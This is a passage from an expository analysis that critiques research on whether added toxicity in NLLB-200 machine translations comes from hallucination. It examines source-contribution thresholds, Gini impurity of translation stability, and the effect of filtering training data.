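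The figure for non-toxic words makes this interpretation doubtful. Only 54.8% of them had a source contribution above 40%, so the other 45.2% would also count as likely hallucinations. The model is unlikely to invent nearly half of its ordinary translations of these descriptions. The average source contribution was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others, so the threshold is in the middle of the normal range.

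A rough calculation gives a lower estimate. Suppose that toxic mistranslations fall below the threshold as often as non-toxic words do, and that all toxic hallucinations fall below it. If h is the share of hallucinations among the toxic words, then

h + 0.452 × (1 − h) = 0.544

This gives h = 0.17, so about 17% of the toxic words would be hallucinations, not 54%. If only 80% of the hallucinations fell below the threshold, that share would be 26%. The share would be smaller if mistranslations also tended to have somewhat lower source contributions than correct translations, as they did in the published examples.

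Absolute values of source contribution also transfer poorly between models. In HalOmi's Spanish examples, which came from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a threshold of 0.4 would separate the two complete hallucinations from the other translations in the table. In the larger version, the average over all translated words was 0.39, just below that threshold. Some of the difference may come from comparing different languages, and single words with whole translations, but a difference in model depth could also shift the values.

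Costa-jussà and colleagues report that the median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic words in 84% of the languages that had any toxicity. The 84% includes differences in either direction, so the result is weaker than it sounds. In 59% of the languages, toxic words were significantly more likely to be below the threshold. With so many sentences, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

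Combining source contribution with the stability of the translation worked better. For each description and template, the researchers checked whether the model translated the description in the same way with 30 different nouns. They used the Gini impurity, which is

G = 1 − the sum of p_k² over all the different translations

Here p_k is the fraction of cases that received translation k. If the model always chose the same translation, G would be 0. If it chose a different one for each noun, G would be 1 − 30 × (1/30)² = 0.97.

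When G was above 0.9 and the source contribution was below 40%, 0.60% of translations contained a toxic word matched to the description, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. These conditions applied to 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. The figures were almost the same in 20 languages that the researchers had set aside, at 11.4% and 22.4%. Still, more than 99% of the translations that met the conditions contained no such toxic word. Costa-jussà and colleagues say the pattern is meant to help explain toxicity, not to detect it.

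Human labels could test the explanation much more directly. The researchers asked native speakers whether the detected words were toxic, and in French only 1 of 898 was a false alarm. They don't report asking whether each word was a hallucination or a mistranslation. Labelling the 897 toxic French words this way would show whether hallucinations and mistranslations have different source contributions.

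### Symptom and cause

Even a correct diagnosis of hallucination would not explain why it happened. At least four causes could produce the same low source contribution, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Why the source contribution might fall | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure bias | The model trusts a faulty prefix because it trained only on correct ones | Train it on its own output and translate the sentence again |
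| Unusual input | The encoder extracts little useful information from the source | Rewrite the source in a more ordinary form |
| Noisy training data | Mismatched sentence pairs teach the model that the source can be ignored | Remove those pairs and train again |
| Weak language direction | The model has learned the target language better than the link to the source | Add more paired sentences for those languages |

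The garbled date's source contribution of 0.23 does not show why the translation failed. A weak language direction is an unlikely cause, because English–Spanish has plenty of training data. The input is unusual, and Dale and colleagues found that many of the severe errors they examined involved typos, dates, very short texts or several sentences joined together. They suggest adding similar examples to the training data. Mismatched training pairs could also have taught the model to produce a sentence about social security, and exposure bias could have led it to continue that sentence after the first wrong word.

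These causes can also combine. An unusual source may trigger a phrase that the model learned from noisy data, and the prefix may then keep the model generating it. It is more useful to know which change would have prevented the error than which cause was the real one.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested one such change. For eight target languages or scripts, they trained small models to translate from English, using either ordinary data or data without pairs in which one side contained more toxic words than the other. With the filtered data, the number of translations flagged by the word lists fell from 2,320 to 247 for Spanish, from 3,697 to 70 for Kinyarwanda and from 1,167 to 129 for Basque. Translation quality hardly changed for these three languages. A milder filter, which still allowed a difference of one toxic word, gave mixed results and slightly increased the number of flagged translations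 for Basque.

This is much better evidence of a cause than a difference in source contribution, because the researchers changed the training data and the errors mostly disappeared. It also casts doubt on whether toxicity with a high source contribution needs a different remedy from toxicity with a low one. Costa-jussà and colleagues recommend cleaning the data for the first and reducing hallucinations for the second. But the strict filter removed 89% of the flagged cases across the eight models, while only 45.6% of the toxic words in the earlier analysis had a high source contribution. The models were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the filter probably prevented many cases with a low source contribution too.

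That would fit with other research on training data. *No Language Left Behind* reports that filtering reduced what it calls hallucinated toxicity in models for six translation directions. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Briakou and Carpuat, which found that models produced degenerate text more often after training on pairs of sentences that differed in meaning from each other.

Across languages, there was almost no correlation between average source contribution and how much toxicity the large model added (0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.18). A language's low average may therefore reflect ordinary properties, such as long words, without making added toxicity more common.

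The timing of a drop in source contribution may be better evidence of the cause than the average is. If the encoder supplies little useful information, the source contribution should be unusually low from the first few words. If the model makes an ordinary mistake and exposure bias then leads to more errors, the source contribution should be normal at the first wrong word and fall afterwards. Researchers would have to compare each value with the usual one for that position, since the source contribution also falls during good translations. They could then replace the first wrong word with a correct one and let the model continue. If the translation recovers, the faulty prefix was sustaining the error.
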